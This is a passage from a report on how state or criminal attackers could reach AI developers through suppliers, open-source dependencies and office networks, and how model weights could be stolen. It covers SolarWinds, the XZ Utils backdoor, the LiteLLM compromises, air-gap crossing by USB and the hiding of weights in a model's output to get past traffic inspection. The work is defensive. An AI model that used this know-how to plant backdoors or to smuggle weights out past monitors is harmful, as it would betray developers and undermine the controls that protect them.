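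*Cybersecurity* (2022), by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, dates the hackers' entry into SolarWinds to as early as January 2019, eight months earlier than previously estimated. SolarWinds still did not know exactly when or how they got in.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | The hackers enter SolarWinds' network and begin studying its systems |
| October 2019 | They make trial changes to a version of Orion to test whether they can insert code |
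| 20 February 2020 | They begin inserting a backdoor, later named SUNBURST |
| Late March 2020 | Customers start to receive the altered update |
| About May 2020 | The hackers start working by hand inside selected customers' networks |
| June 2020 | They remove their code from SolarWinds' systems |
| 12 December 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack from outside the company |

The hackers attacked SolarWinds' build system, which turns source code into a finished program, and inserted the backdoor during that process. They did not change the stored source code, where a programmer might have noticed. SolarWinds then signed the program and sent it out as an update, so customers who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

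Two customers had asked SolarWinds for help with suspicious activity that the company later thought might be connected to the backdoor. SolarWinds investigated one of these cases with the customer and two security companies, but none of them found the backdoor.

### From 18,000 recipients to about a hundred victims

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the altered versions of Orion. Some never installed them, and others installed them on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the hackers.

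On the remaining servers, the backdoor stayed silent for at least two weeks. It then sent the hackers the name of the organisation's internal network, followed by a list of the security software on the server. It hid these messages in the lookups that computers use to find internet addresses. Netresec's *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor* (2021) decodes the replies, which were commands to keep waiting, stop for good or open a second channel for the hackers. The default command was to wait, for between half an hour and a month. One server first made contact on 4 July 2020 and three days later received the order to stop.

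The hackers thus got into these organisations before choosing which ones to spy on. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) estimates that they spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools to use against them. They installed separate implants on the chosen networks and tried to keep anyone who found an implant from tracing it back to Orion.

In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, then at the White House, said the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. HSToday quotes her as saying that the potential access "far exceeded the number of known compromises". Her figures include break-ins that did not involve SolarWinds software, which made up as much as 30 percent of the total. Excluding those leaves as few as 76 victims, which fits SolarWinds' own estimate of fewer than 100. If there were 76, the hackers pursued roughly one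 in 240 of the customers that downloaded the update.

The hackers used some victims mainly to reach others. Neuberger said they had breached some technology companies for this purpose (Bing, 2021, *White House cyber adviser says it will take several months to investigate*). Herr and colleagues describe a similar case at Mimecast, an email security company. Hackers compromised a certificate that protected its connections to Microsoft's cloud, which exposed up to 3,600 customers, but Mimecast believed they had targeted fewer than ten.

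The SolarWinds hack is strong evidence that states gain wide access first and choose targets later, though in this case they chose within weeks or months. The hackers disabled the backdoor on some servers and removed it from new versions of Orion in June, giving up footholds they might have kept for years. They were more patient with the supplier, spending about 14 months inside SolarWinds before customers received the backdoor. An intelligence service with that kind of access could also wait to send out the malicious update until a particular customer became valuable.

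### Which suppliers can reach an AI developer?

An AI developer depends on several kinds of supplier, whose access varies with the contract and the technical set-up.

| Supplier | What an intruder there might reach | What narrows the route | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Machines that store or run models | Encryption keys that only the developer controls, and narrow permissions | Specialised hardware and engineering time |
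| Data-centre operator | The machines themselves and the network for managing them | A separate management network and supervised visits | Staff on site and slower repairs |
| Data-labelling firm | Unreleased models, training examples | Accounts that expire, full logging, no route to internal systems | Slower work, or more expensive in-house staff |
| Outside evaluator | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards | Tests inside an isolated environment that the developer runs | Slower and less independent testing |
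| Business software | Email, documents and login tokens | Fewer products, with limited permissions | Lost convenience and time for reviews |

A recent break-in at Fireworks AI, a cloud host that runs AI models for other companies, resembled Cloud Hopper. In October 2026, Fireworks discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) traces incidents at three of its customers to this misuse. At Uber, the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driving licence data without setting off an alert. The code editor company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agents' work. Those records contained other credentials, which led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace. Notion found that the exposed data included conversations with its AI assistant.

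The following month, The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reported that attackers had stolen customers' prompts from three AI hosting firms. The largest AI developers mostly rely on much bigger cloud companies, which can spend more on security. But size doesn't guarantee safety, since Cloud Hopper affected five of the world's ten largest technology service providers.

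Data-centre operators may be able to reach a server even when its owner has locked down every ordinary login. Their staff have physical access to the machine, and the chip that lets technicians restart it or reinstall its software remotely often has its own network connection. A developer can take control of those connections, but its own staff must then do work that the operator would otherwise do.

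Data-labelling firms and evaluators need access to models that the public cannot use. The contractors who misused an API key for Claude Mythos Preview got the key through a labelling vendor's environment. The AI training company Mercor lost Meta as a client because of a breach (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). The risk of losing such a large customer gives a supplier a good reason to improve its security, but also a reason to keep quiet about a break-in, as HPE's managers did.

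Developers also share vendors. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at all three companies involved one firm. A state that wanted to watch several leading developers might find it more useful to compromise such a firm than any one developer.

Business software is usually furthest from the model weights, but it is also the easiest to overlook. Cathedral's AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Attackers can also use old credentials. In October 2026, an attacker used a key that the makers of LiteLLM, a tool popular with AI developers, had exposed in May and never cancelled. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that a malicious version followed and was downloaded about 49,000 times.

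### What the controls can and cannot do

Waiting before installing an update protects only against attacks that are discovered quickly. The malicious version of LiteLLM was available for about two hours, so a one-day delay would have avoided it. SUNBURST went undiscovered for more than eight months after customers first received it. Few companies could wait that long, and those that did would leave known flaws unfixed, like the year-old firewall flaw at the Littleton utility.

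Cutting a server off from the internet stopped SUNBURST. However, staff must then bring in updates some other way, and any feature that depends on an outside service no longer works. That may be acceptable for a few systems that hold model weights, but hardly for a whole office.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with different credentials and compares the results, so an intruder would have to alter all three in the same way. Customers cannot do this themselves without the source code, but they can ask a supplier to do it. A large AI developer may have enough bargaining power to insist.

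For suppliers that log in to a developer's network, David recommends limiting what each key can access and which network addresses can use it, sending suppliers as little data as possible, and practising how to cut one off quickly. A developer can also keep a supplier's access closed until an employee approves a particular job. This would have made Cloud Hopper harder, though an intruder could still wait for an approved job and use the connection then. Repairs would also take longer, and somebody would have to be available at night to approve them.

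These are ordinary precautions, but organisations often fail to take them. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021) cites a review of 23 federal agencies, none of which had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing supply-chain risks.

Having fewer suppliers also reduces the risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer has 50 suppliers with lasting access, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of containing a state intruder. The chance that at least one does is about 64 percent (1 − 0.98^50). With ten suppliers, it is about 18 percent. A sales tool is much less dangerous than a cloud host, so a developer would do best to start by cutting suppliers that can reach its research systems. Those are also the hardest to drop, because a developer that cuts off its cloud host in an emergency may have to stop training its models.

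## How do patient attackers get into open-source code that labs use?

Open-source projects publish their code and accept changes from volunteers, so a patient attacker can get in by offering to help, without first having to break into a company as the SolarWinds hackers did. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing this with XZ Utils, a compression tool on nearly every Linux system. Other attackers have put malicious code into AI software much faster, mostly by stealing the keys a project uses to publish its releases.

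### What a dependency can do

A dependency is a package of ready-made code that a program needs to run. A program that trains an AI model might use PyTorch for the mathematics. PyTorch has dependencies of its own, and those have others, so the total can reach hundreds. Many come from public registries where anybody can publish, such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) says it is up to users to review a package before installing it.

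A package normally runs with the same permissions as the person or program that loads it. A malicious one can read that user's files, including saved passwords and keys, and send them to the attacker. Some packages can run code as soon as somebody installs them. Martin reports that the malicious version of LiteLLM from October 2026 ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

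### The XZ Utils backdoor

Lasse Collin designed the XZ file format with others in the 2000s and maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened to the project from its mailing list and public code changes.

On 29 October 2021 Jia Tan sent the mailing list a small, harmless improvement, followed by others that still look harmless. In April 2022 a stranger called Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four pieces of it. A second stranger, Dennis Ens, joined in. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project.

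The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. Somebody had probably invented the people behind them to make Collin share control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a first release. Two days later, Jia Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from a Google service that automatically tests open-source software. In June another newcomer, Hans Jansen, contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on.

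On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan hid malicious code in some of the project's test files. Compression software needs such files, and people can't read the data in them, so nobody was likely to examine them closely. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Its release archive, the bundle that makers of Linux systems download and build, contained a script that was missing from the public code. The script extracted the malicious code from the test files and added it to the finished software.

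Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, three popular versions of Linux, had indirectly connected XZ Utils to SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, although XZ Utils itself has nothing to do with logging in. This connection let whoever controlled the backdoor run any command on an affected server without logging in.

Jia Tan then had to hurry because the developers of systemd, the Linux component that linked XZ Utils to SSH, were about to remove the link for unrelated reasons. They did so on 5 March. Fedora's testers were also seeing errors that the backdoor caused. Jia Tan released version 5.6.1 with a repaired backdoor and a misleading explanation of the repair. Jansen and several other unknown people urged Debian to adopt it, and Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

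Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that SSH logins on a test machine were using a lot of processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March, five weeks after the first malicious release. In that warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he wrote that few Linux systems had adopted the affected versions and that most of those were test editions.

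The delay came from clumsy programming. A faster backdoor would probably have reached the stable editions that companies run on their servers, giving its owner a way into affected servers at banks, ministries and AI companies. The owner could have waited much longer than the SolarWinds hackers, who selected their victims within months, because the backdoor would have done nothing visible until somebody used it.

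### Who was Jia Tan?

Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name, and Mastronardi (2026) argues in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, that nobody may ever do so. The long preparation and invented supporters suggest an organised group, and an intelligence service is an obvious suspect. But a small team could have done this work part-time, and criminals would also pay well for access to so many servers.

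Amateur investigators looked for clues in the time zones attached to Jia Tan's code changes. Most were consistent with China, but a few matched eastern Europe. The programmer Alejandro Colomar guessed that the exceptions dated from visits to an intelligence agency. joeyh (2024) replied in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* that Collin had processed many of those changes himself, which would explain why they carried his time zone. The Chinese time zone is weak evidence too, because anyone can change their computer's time zone setting.

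The XZ Utils attack should worry AI developers whether or not a state was responsible. If one was, the attack is one of the best examples of a state working for years towards access before choosing whom to use it on. If not, somebody with far fewer resources nearly managed the same thing. We can infer little from it about how common such attacks are, since backdoors that didn't slow anything down may have gone unnoticed.

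### Faster attacks on AI software

In December 2022, someone attacked PyTorch without infiltrating the project. PyTorch hosted one dependency of its nightly build, a test version with the newest features, on its own server. The attacker uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, the public package index, and the standard installer downloaded that one instead. PyTorch (2022) warned that the package could upload login keys, settings that often contain passwords, and up to 1,000 files from a user's home folder. Users of the stable version were not affected. According to the security company Wiz (2022), the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

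Two years later, attackers interfered with the automatic process that builds Ultralytics, a computer vision package. They published two malicious versions that way, then two more with an old publishing key that the project had never cancelled. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) found in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the releases mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. The victims were fairly lucky, because code that can run a mining program can usually steal keys as well.

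In September 2025 a worm, or self-spreading program, infected packages on npm. It searched infected machines for keys to the big cloud services and to GitHub, the website where many projects keep their code. It also used stolen credentials to publish infected versions of more packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) puts the number of compromised packages at over 500. Some of them belonged to the security firm CrowdStrike, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). A similar attack in May 2026 affected the official Python package of the French AI developer Mistral, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*.

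The criminal group TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM through Trivy, a free security scanner that many projects run on their code. On 19 March 2026, the group published a malicious version of Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that it also replaced the code behind 75 of the 76 version labels of an add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub, so projects set to use an old version of the add-on got malicious code too. Trivy's team contained the attack within about three hours. But three days later Aqua, the company behind Trivy, disclosed that the attackers had regained access, according to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*.

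LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner as part of its release process. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that Trivy shared an environment with the keys for publishing LiteLLM, so the malicious version of Trivy could read them. On 24 March the attackers used the keys to put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes, but Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* says three hours. Snyk reports 3.4 million LiteLLM downloads a day, which works out to about 94,000 in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours, though many of those would have been older versions.

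LiteLLM tightened its release process after that, but attackers got through it again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) describes how an attacker used the key exposed in May to gain an owner's control over all of LiteLLM's code, then spent 11 days collecting other employees' access. The attacker first tried to change the release process but could not get the necessary approval, so they used the owner's powers to turn off the approval requirement. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes more often.

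| Attack | How long the code was available | Known reach | What it took or installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Up to five days | Linux users of the test version, number unknown | Login keys, settings and personal files |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Five weeks | Mostly test editions of Linux | A hidden way into servers |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Over 12 hours | Unknown | A program that mines cryptocurrency |
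| npm worm, 2025 | At least two weeks, across many packages | Over 500 packages | Keys to GitHub and cloud services |
| Trivy, March 2026 | About three hours at first | One release and 75 version labels | Keys from projects' build systems |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes or three hours | Over 2,500 organisations, in a machine-written summary from the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) | Cloud keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets |
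| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About two hours | About 49,000 downloads | Cloud keys and other credentials |

Most of these attackers seem to have wanted money quickly. Within about four and a half hours of the October release, somebody was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. Australian police have charged two men who they allege belong to TeamPCP.

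A state could steal keys in the same way and save them for later. The key used in the October attack still worked after four and a half months. Some fast attacks also leave the attacker a way back in. Markovic (2026) reports in *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* that a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, installed a lasting backdoor on programmers' computers.

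A fast attack may be the better choice for a state that wants to be inside an AI lab two years from now. It can collect credentials from thousands of organisations in a few hours, without two years of volunteer work on compression software such as XZ. But fast attacks attract attention, and victims who hear of one can replace every key the affected machine could reach. Routine key replacement would not have removed the XZ backdoor, because it did not depend on stolen keys.

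### Which defences would have stopped the XZ backdoor?

A project can pin a dependency, which means fixing the exact version it will install. Pinning is safest with a checksum, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file. A version label alone is weaker, because the attackers in the Trivy case could move labels to malicious code. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy at all. A lab that had pinned XZ Utils to a 2022 release would have been safe until it updated. If it had then pinned version 5.6.1, the malicious file would have matched the recorded checksum.

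A week's wait before each update would have avoided the PyTorch, Ultralytics and LiteLLM attacks, but not the XZ backdoor, which took five weeks to discover. Waiting also delays security fixes, which has become more dangerous. LiteLLM (2026) warns that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix as an immediate guide to the flaw it repairs, so LiteLLM plans to offer early access to the most serious fixes before publishing them. And waiting relies on other people updating sooner. Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was running a test edition of Debian, and if everyone had waited five weeks, it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

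A company with a private mirror keeps its own copies of approved packages, and its computers install only from there. A stranger's PyPI package with the same name as an internal one can't get in unless somebody approves it, so a mirror would have stopped the PyTorch attack. A mirror also gives the company one place to remove a bad package and look up which machines installed it. But the XZ release would probably have passed into most mirrors, because it came from the project's own maintainer and looked like a routine update. Checking every new version thoroughly would take many more engineers than most companies assign to the job.

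Signed provenance is a cryptographically signed record of the source code and build system that produced a package. PyPI's staff used such records to investigate the Ultralytics attack and found that the first malicious versions had come through the project's normal build process, while the later ones had no record. An installer that required a record would have rejected those later versions, but it would have accepted LiteLLM's October release, which the company admits its own pipeline "built, signed and published".

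Jia Tan had permission to publish XZ Utils, so a signature on a backdoored release would have been genuine. On the day Freund published his warning, Liguori (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, pointed out that the attacker clearly had the signing key, and therefore distrusted even older releases from the project's website. Feross Aboukhadijeh, the founder of the security company Socket, told Duo that an attack by the person authorised to publish is especially hard to deal with. If users had accepted only releases built automatically from the public code, Jia Tan would have had to put the extra script in that code, where other programmers might have noticed it.

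A build is reproducible if everyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets an identical file. Independent groups can then compare their files, as SolarWinds now does internally. The method works only if the compiler, the program that turns source code into a finished program, has not been tampered with.

Reproducible builds would not have exposed the XZ backdoor if everyone had started with Jia Tan's release archive, because they would all have built the same backdoored software. Comparing the archive with the public code would have revealed the extra script, but release archives often contain legitimate files that are missing from the public code, so the script's presence alone would not have looked suspicious. After the discovery, Arch Linux and another operating system, Haiku, switched to using the public code directly. One of Jia Tan's first contributions, in 2021, had apparently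 fixed a problem with reproducible builds.

Removing a dependency that systemd did not need, as its developers were already doing, would have been the simplest way to defeat the backdoor. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had never connected XZ Utils to SSH, so the backdoor could not give its owner access to servers running them. An AI developer can likewise install only what training requires on its most sensitive machines. Researchers will lose some convenient tools, and somebody has to keep refusing requests to put them back.

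### Can AI review catch planted code?

AI models are now good at finding accidental flaws. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how researchers at Wiz used Claude Code to find several serious ones in LiteLLM. It is less clear how well models find deliberately hidden code, and the XZ case contains both easy and hard examples.

Four days after the first malicious release, Jia Tan added a typo to a test that checks whether a Linux security feature is available. The typo made the test fail every time, so the XZ program would never use the feature. Collin seems to have missed it. A current AI model would very probably detect the typo, because it is in readable code and the model could run the test to confirm it.

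The backdoor itself would be harder to find. Most of it was in unreadable test data, and the script that activated it never appeared in the code changes reviewers normally see. An AI model reviewing those changes one by one might have approved them all. It would have had a much better chance of catching the backdoor if asked to explain every difference between the release archive and the public code. AI developers could now afford to do this for every package they use. PyPI also advises projects to refuse files that people cannot read, though a compression tool would have to make exceptions or generate its test files from readable code.

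Attackers can use the same models, and can rewrite a backdoor until none of them detects it. AI also reduces the human effort that a patient attack takes. Whoever was behind Jia Tan did more than two years of useful work on one project to build a reputation. AI agents could do similar work on dozens of projects at once, under different names, while other fake accounts complained about slow maintainers. Some automation of this kind already exists. When users tried to discuss the March attack on LiteLLM, hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

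Better tools would not have helped Collin with the work. Mastronardi notes that large companies pay for much of the work on the Linux kernel, while many small projects that other software depends on get little support. An AI developer could find out which of its dependencies rely on a single volunteer and pay for a second maintainer whose identity it has checked. This would cost very little compared with training a model and would make it harder for an attacker like Jia Tan to become indispensable.

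## Can a foothold in the office network reach an isolated training cluster?

An intruder in the office network can often reach an isolated training cluster, because employees still have to log in to it, repair it and bring in new code and data. Stealing the model weights is harder, because they fill terabytes and copying them out can take years if hardware limits the outgoing traffic. An intruder can copy training methods out much faster, and can sabotage a model without taking anything out.

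In the strictest sense, an "isolated" cluster is air-gapped, with no connection to any other network. RAND asks for this only at SL5, and even then exempts models that serve customers. Weaker isolation leaves a few guarded connections in place. A company can also be wrong about which kind it has. In 2026, some AI test environments that their operators believed were isolated had internet access by mistake.

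### What still crosses the gap

| What crosses | Why the company wants it | What an intruder in the office could do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared logins | Employees need only one account | Enter the cluster with a stolen or forged office login |
| Administrators' laptops | Somebody has to configure the machines | Wait for an administrator to log in, then send commands through the open session |
| Code and data imports | New training runs need new programs and data | Alter the files before they go in |
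| Hardware management controllers | Technicians can restart or reinstall servers remotely | Reinstall a server with altered software |
| Monitoring | Staff need to know when machines fail | Send commands, if the monitoring software accepts them |
| Backups | A failure could otherwise destroy months of training | Copy the weights from the backup, or alter what the company later restores |
| Removable media | Files have to move without a network | Infect a drive in the office and wait for someone to carry it in |
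| People | Someone has to do all of the above | Deceive, recruit or pressure a person with access |

Some of these routes, especially removable media, have a long public record of use in attacks. The SolarWinds hackers entered their victims' networks through network management software, which does much the same job as a cluster's monitoring tools. The concern about backups and management controllers is based more on what these systems can do than on past attacks.

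Shared logins are the easiest route to overlook, since a company can separate two networks and still let the same account into both. Microsoft used to worry little about employees using one identity everywhere, because strict boundaries separated its networks. It now warns that an attacker who compromises one such identity can gain access to every environment a company has. Backups can also undo isolation. RAND points out that thieves can steal the weights of a well-protected model if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

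### The clean source principle

Security specialists judge such routes by the clean source principle. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* defines it as requiring everything a system's security depends on to be as trustworthy as the system itself. Anyone who controls something that controls the cluster also controls the cluster, so the cluster is no more trustworthy than whatever administers it.

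An intruder can reach the cluster through several intermediate systems. Suppose an engineer administers the cluster from a laptop, and the IT department installs updates on that laptop from a management server. A helpdesk employee runs the server with an ordinary office account. An intruder who controls the office identity system can reset that account's password, log in to the management server and install a program on the laptop. When the engineer next connects to the cluster, the program can send its own commands. The engineer's hardware security key does not prevent this, because the engineer has logged in legitimately.

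Microsoft says most companies have many thousands of these relationships, some of which loop back on themselves, and that attackers often explore them with automated tools. SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) says companies constantly violate the principle. SpecterOps makes software for mapping such relationships, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. But Microsoft itself violated the principle when it gave the engineer from Affirmed Networks a new corporate login to use on an old, compromised device.

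Companies often place a gateway between ordinary laptops and their most sensitive systems. The gateway can record a session and block some commands, but an intruder who controls an administrator's laptop can do whatever the gateway lets the administrator do. Some gateway makers argue that their products make it safe to connect from a less secure laptop. Microsoft disagrees, citing its experience investigating break-ins.

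Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* instead recommends a "closed loop", in which administrators can use only trustworthy devices, accounts and intermediate systems. For a training cluster, each administrator would need a second computer that is never used for email or websites and that the office IT department cannot manage. Microsoft would start with a new machine from the manufacturer. It also describes a much more rigorous review of every component, including the operating system's installation files, but considers this a lower priority except for organisations that face highly sophisticated attackers, as a leading AI developer does.

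The principle is about control, so it permits connections that give the office no control over the cluster. For example, a cluster can send temperature readings to the office through a device that physically allows data to travel only one way, so nobody in the office can use it to send a command back. The drawback is that an engineer who sees a fault at night has to travel to the cluster, or to another protected site, to fix it.

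### How attackers have crossed air gaps

Disconnecting a network still leaves other routes in. In 2008 a flash drive carried malware into classified American military networks, according to an official article about an interview with William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary (Pellerin 2010, *Lynn*). Lynn said elsewhere that someone in the Middle East had used a drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to CHDS, an American homeland security centre. Until then, he said, the defence department had not thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

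The malware, Agent.btz, was a worm that copied itself between removable drives and computers. It was a variant of a three-year-old program that the security company Symantec had rated as a very low risk. The Pentagon still needed nearly 14 months to remove it and banned removable drives for more than a year, according to *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010). The general in charge could not find out for over a month how many computers the military had on its network.

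Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service, but some people who had worked on the clean-up doubted it. Nobody could say how much information had leaked, if any. The worm had crossed the air gap into the classified networks and could open a backdoor, but those networks had hardly any connection to the internet, so its owner may have been unable to use the backdoor or even to learn that it existed.

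The creators of Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, designed it to sabotage industrial equipment by reprogramming its controllers, so they did not need to get anything out. Their likely target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Each copy recorded the computers it had passed through. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. At one of them, somebody had put the same infected USB drive into three computers. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) adds that all the infections began outside the plant. The attackers had apparently infected organisations from which the worm was likely to reach Natanz.

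Engineers often program such controllers from computers that are not on any network. Symantec speculates that the worm first spread through an organisation's ordinary network and then reached these computers on a removable drive. The worm could also hide in the project files of Step 7, the software that engineers used to program the controllers, and run when someone opened an infected project. An AI developer's engineers could likewise carry altered training code into an isolated cluster.

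Stuxnet's creators could not count on sending it commands inside the plant, so they built all the instructions for the sabotage into the worm. To do that, they needed to know exactly how the equipment was set up. According to Symantec, an insider or an earlier piece of malware may have stolen the design documents. An intruder in an AI developer's office network could find the equivalent information in the training code and the plans for the cluster.

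The security company ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 toolkits then publicly known for attacking air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap. Most began with a foothold on a computer connected to the internet, which an intruder in an AI developer's office network would also have. When someone plugged a USB drive into that computer, the malware added malicious code to the drive. The code ran once the drive was connected to an isolated computer, where it collected files and hid them on the drive. The attacker received the files when someone plugged the drive back into the first computer.

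About half the toolkits could only bring data out, so the attackers could not send new commands to the isolated network. A few did not use a connected computer at all, which suggests that the attackers relied on a person on site.

Academic researchers have demonstrated many other ways to get data across an air gap, such as radio signals from a computer's own components. ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using one. But attacks on isolated machines are harder to discover because security products on them cannot send data back to their makers, and several of the toolkits had been in use for years before anyone exposed them. ESET's review can therefore establish that USB drives have been good enough for many attackers, but not that the other methods have gone unused.

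All 17 toolkits targeted Windows, while AI training servers normally run Linux. That protects a cluster from those toolkits, but a state that wanted the weights could write a Linux version, and an administrator's laptop may run Windows.

Attackers have kept using the method since ESET's review. A group called GoldenJackal stole sensitive information from European governments' air-gapped systems on at least three occasions, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean toolkit that carries commands in and stolen files out in a hidden folder disguised as the Windows recycle bin. Another part hides the files already on a drive and replaces them with malicious shortcuts of the same name. Park names no organisation whose air gap the group crossed, so the paper is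 evidence of the group's intentions and skills but not of a successful theft.

### How long would it take to copy the weights?

Thousands of government documents can fit on a small drive, but model weights are much larger, so a defender can help protect them by limiting how much data leaves the cluster. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

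The time needed to transfer stolen data is the amount of data divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second. The table compares this with slower connections, with weights that a thief has compressed to a quarter of their size, and with 100 megabytes of source code.

| Outgoing speed | 1 terabyte of weights | The same weights at a quarter of the size | 100 megabytes of source code |
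|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | Less than a second |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days | 13 minutes |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 7.6 months | 2.2 hours |

A thief may accept a slightly damaged copy of the model, which allows heavier compression and a faster theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models a theft from a server that answers the public's questions, where defenders inspect outgoing traffic and the thief has to hide the weights in normal-looking output. The theft then takes M ÷ (c × s × B), where M is the size of the model, c is how many times smaller the thief can make it, s is the fraction of the output that can carry hidden data, and B is the outgoing speed. A thief who compresses a one-terabyte model to a quarter of its size and hides it in 1 percent of a 1 Gbit/s stream needs only 2.3 days, so inspecting the traffic is a poor substitute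 for limiting its speed.

A slower theft also gives the defenders more time to notice it. If they have a 1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs 93 days has about a 39 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, and one who needs 2.5 years has about a one in 11,000 chance. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size raises these chances to 79 percent and 10 percent, so a company that sets its limit by the full size of its model may be much less safe than it thinks.

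Arriving early doesn't give an intruder more time to copy the weights, because copying can't start until they exist. A theft that takes two and a half years would also yield an outdated model. But early access could help the intruder weaken the bandwidth limit. If the limit is a software setting that an office administrator can change, an intruder with that administrator's account can raise it. RAND's SL4 therefore puts the limit in hardware. The limit also has to cover all connections combined, since ten connections limited to 1 Mbit/s each would let a terabyte out in about nine days.

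A limit on network traffic does not stop anyone from carrying out a drive. Someone who walks out with a terabyte in ten minutes has moved data at an average of 13 Gbit/s. RAND's SL5 includes strict rules meant to prevent even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

### Can the company still use its model?

Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed thought output limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

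Whether a connection of 100 kbit/s is enough depends largely on what the company uses the model for. It can carry about 12,500 characters of plain text a second, roughly as much as 500 people can read in that time. That could be enough for a research team, but it is far too little for a chatbot with millions of users. AI agents that write code all day would also use up that capacity much faster than human readers.

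The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires a hardware limit, which they acknowledge works only if the weights are much larger than the output the company needs. They suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and summarising results before they leave the weight enclave. They have not yet settled on specific limits.

Text also compresses better than weights do, so compressing the model's legitimate output lets a company set a tighter bandwidth limit without losing much. For the most capable models, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes also having a weaker model outside the protected area write the full answer for the user. The weaker model would send questions to the stronger one, which could reply with only a small number of bits. This would use far less bandwidth, but some tasks presumably need more of the stronger model's output than a few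 short replies.

A tight limit also makes it hard to train one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues would require the company to move anything above the limit on encrypted physical media. Encryption protects the data if somebody steals a drive, but the company would regularly be plugging drives into its most sensitive machines and would have to inspect each drive carefully.

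At least one developer, Anthropic, had a preliminary version of its cap on outgoing data in place by May 2025.

### Why methods and sabotage are harder to stop

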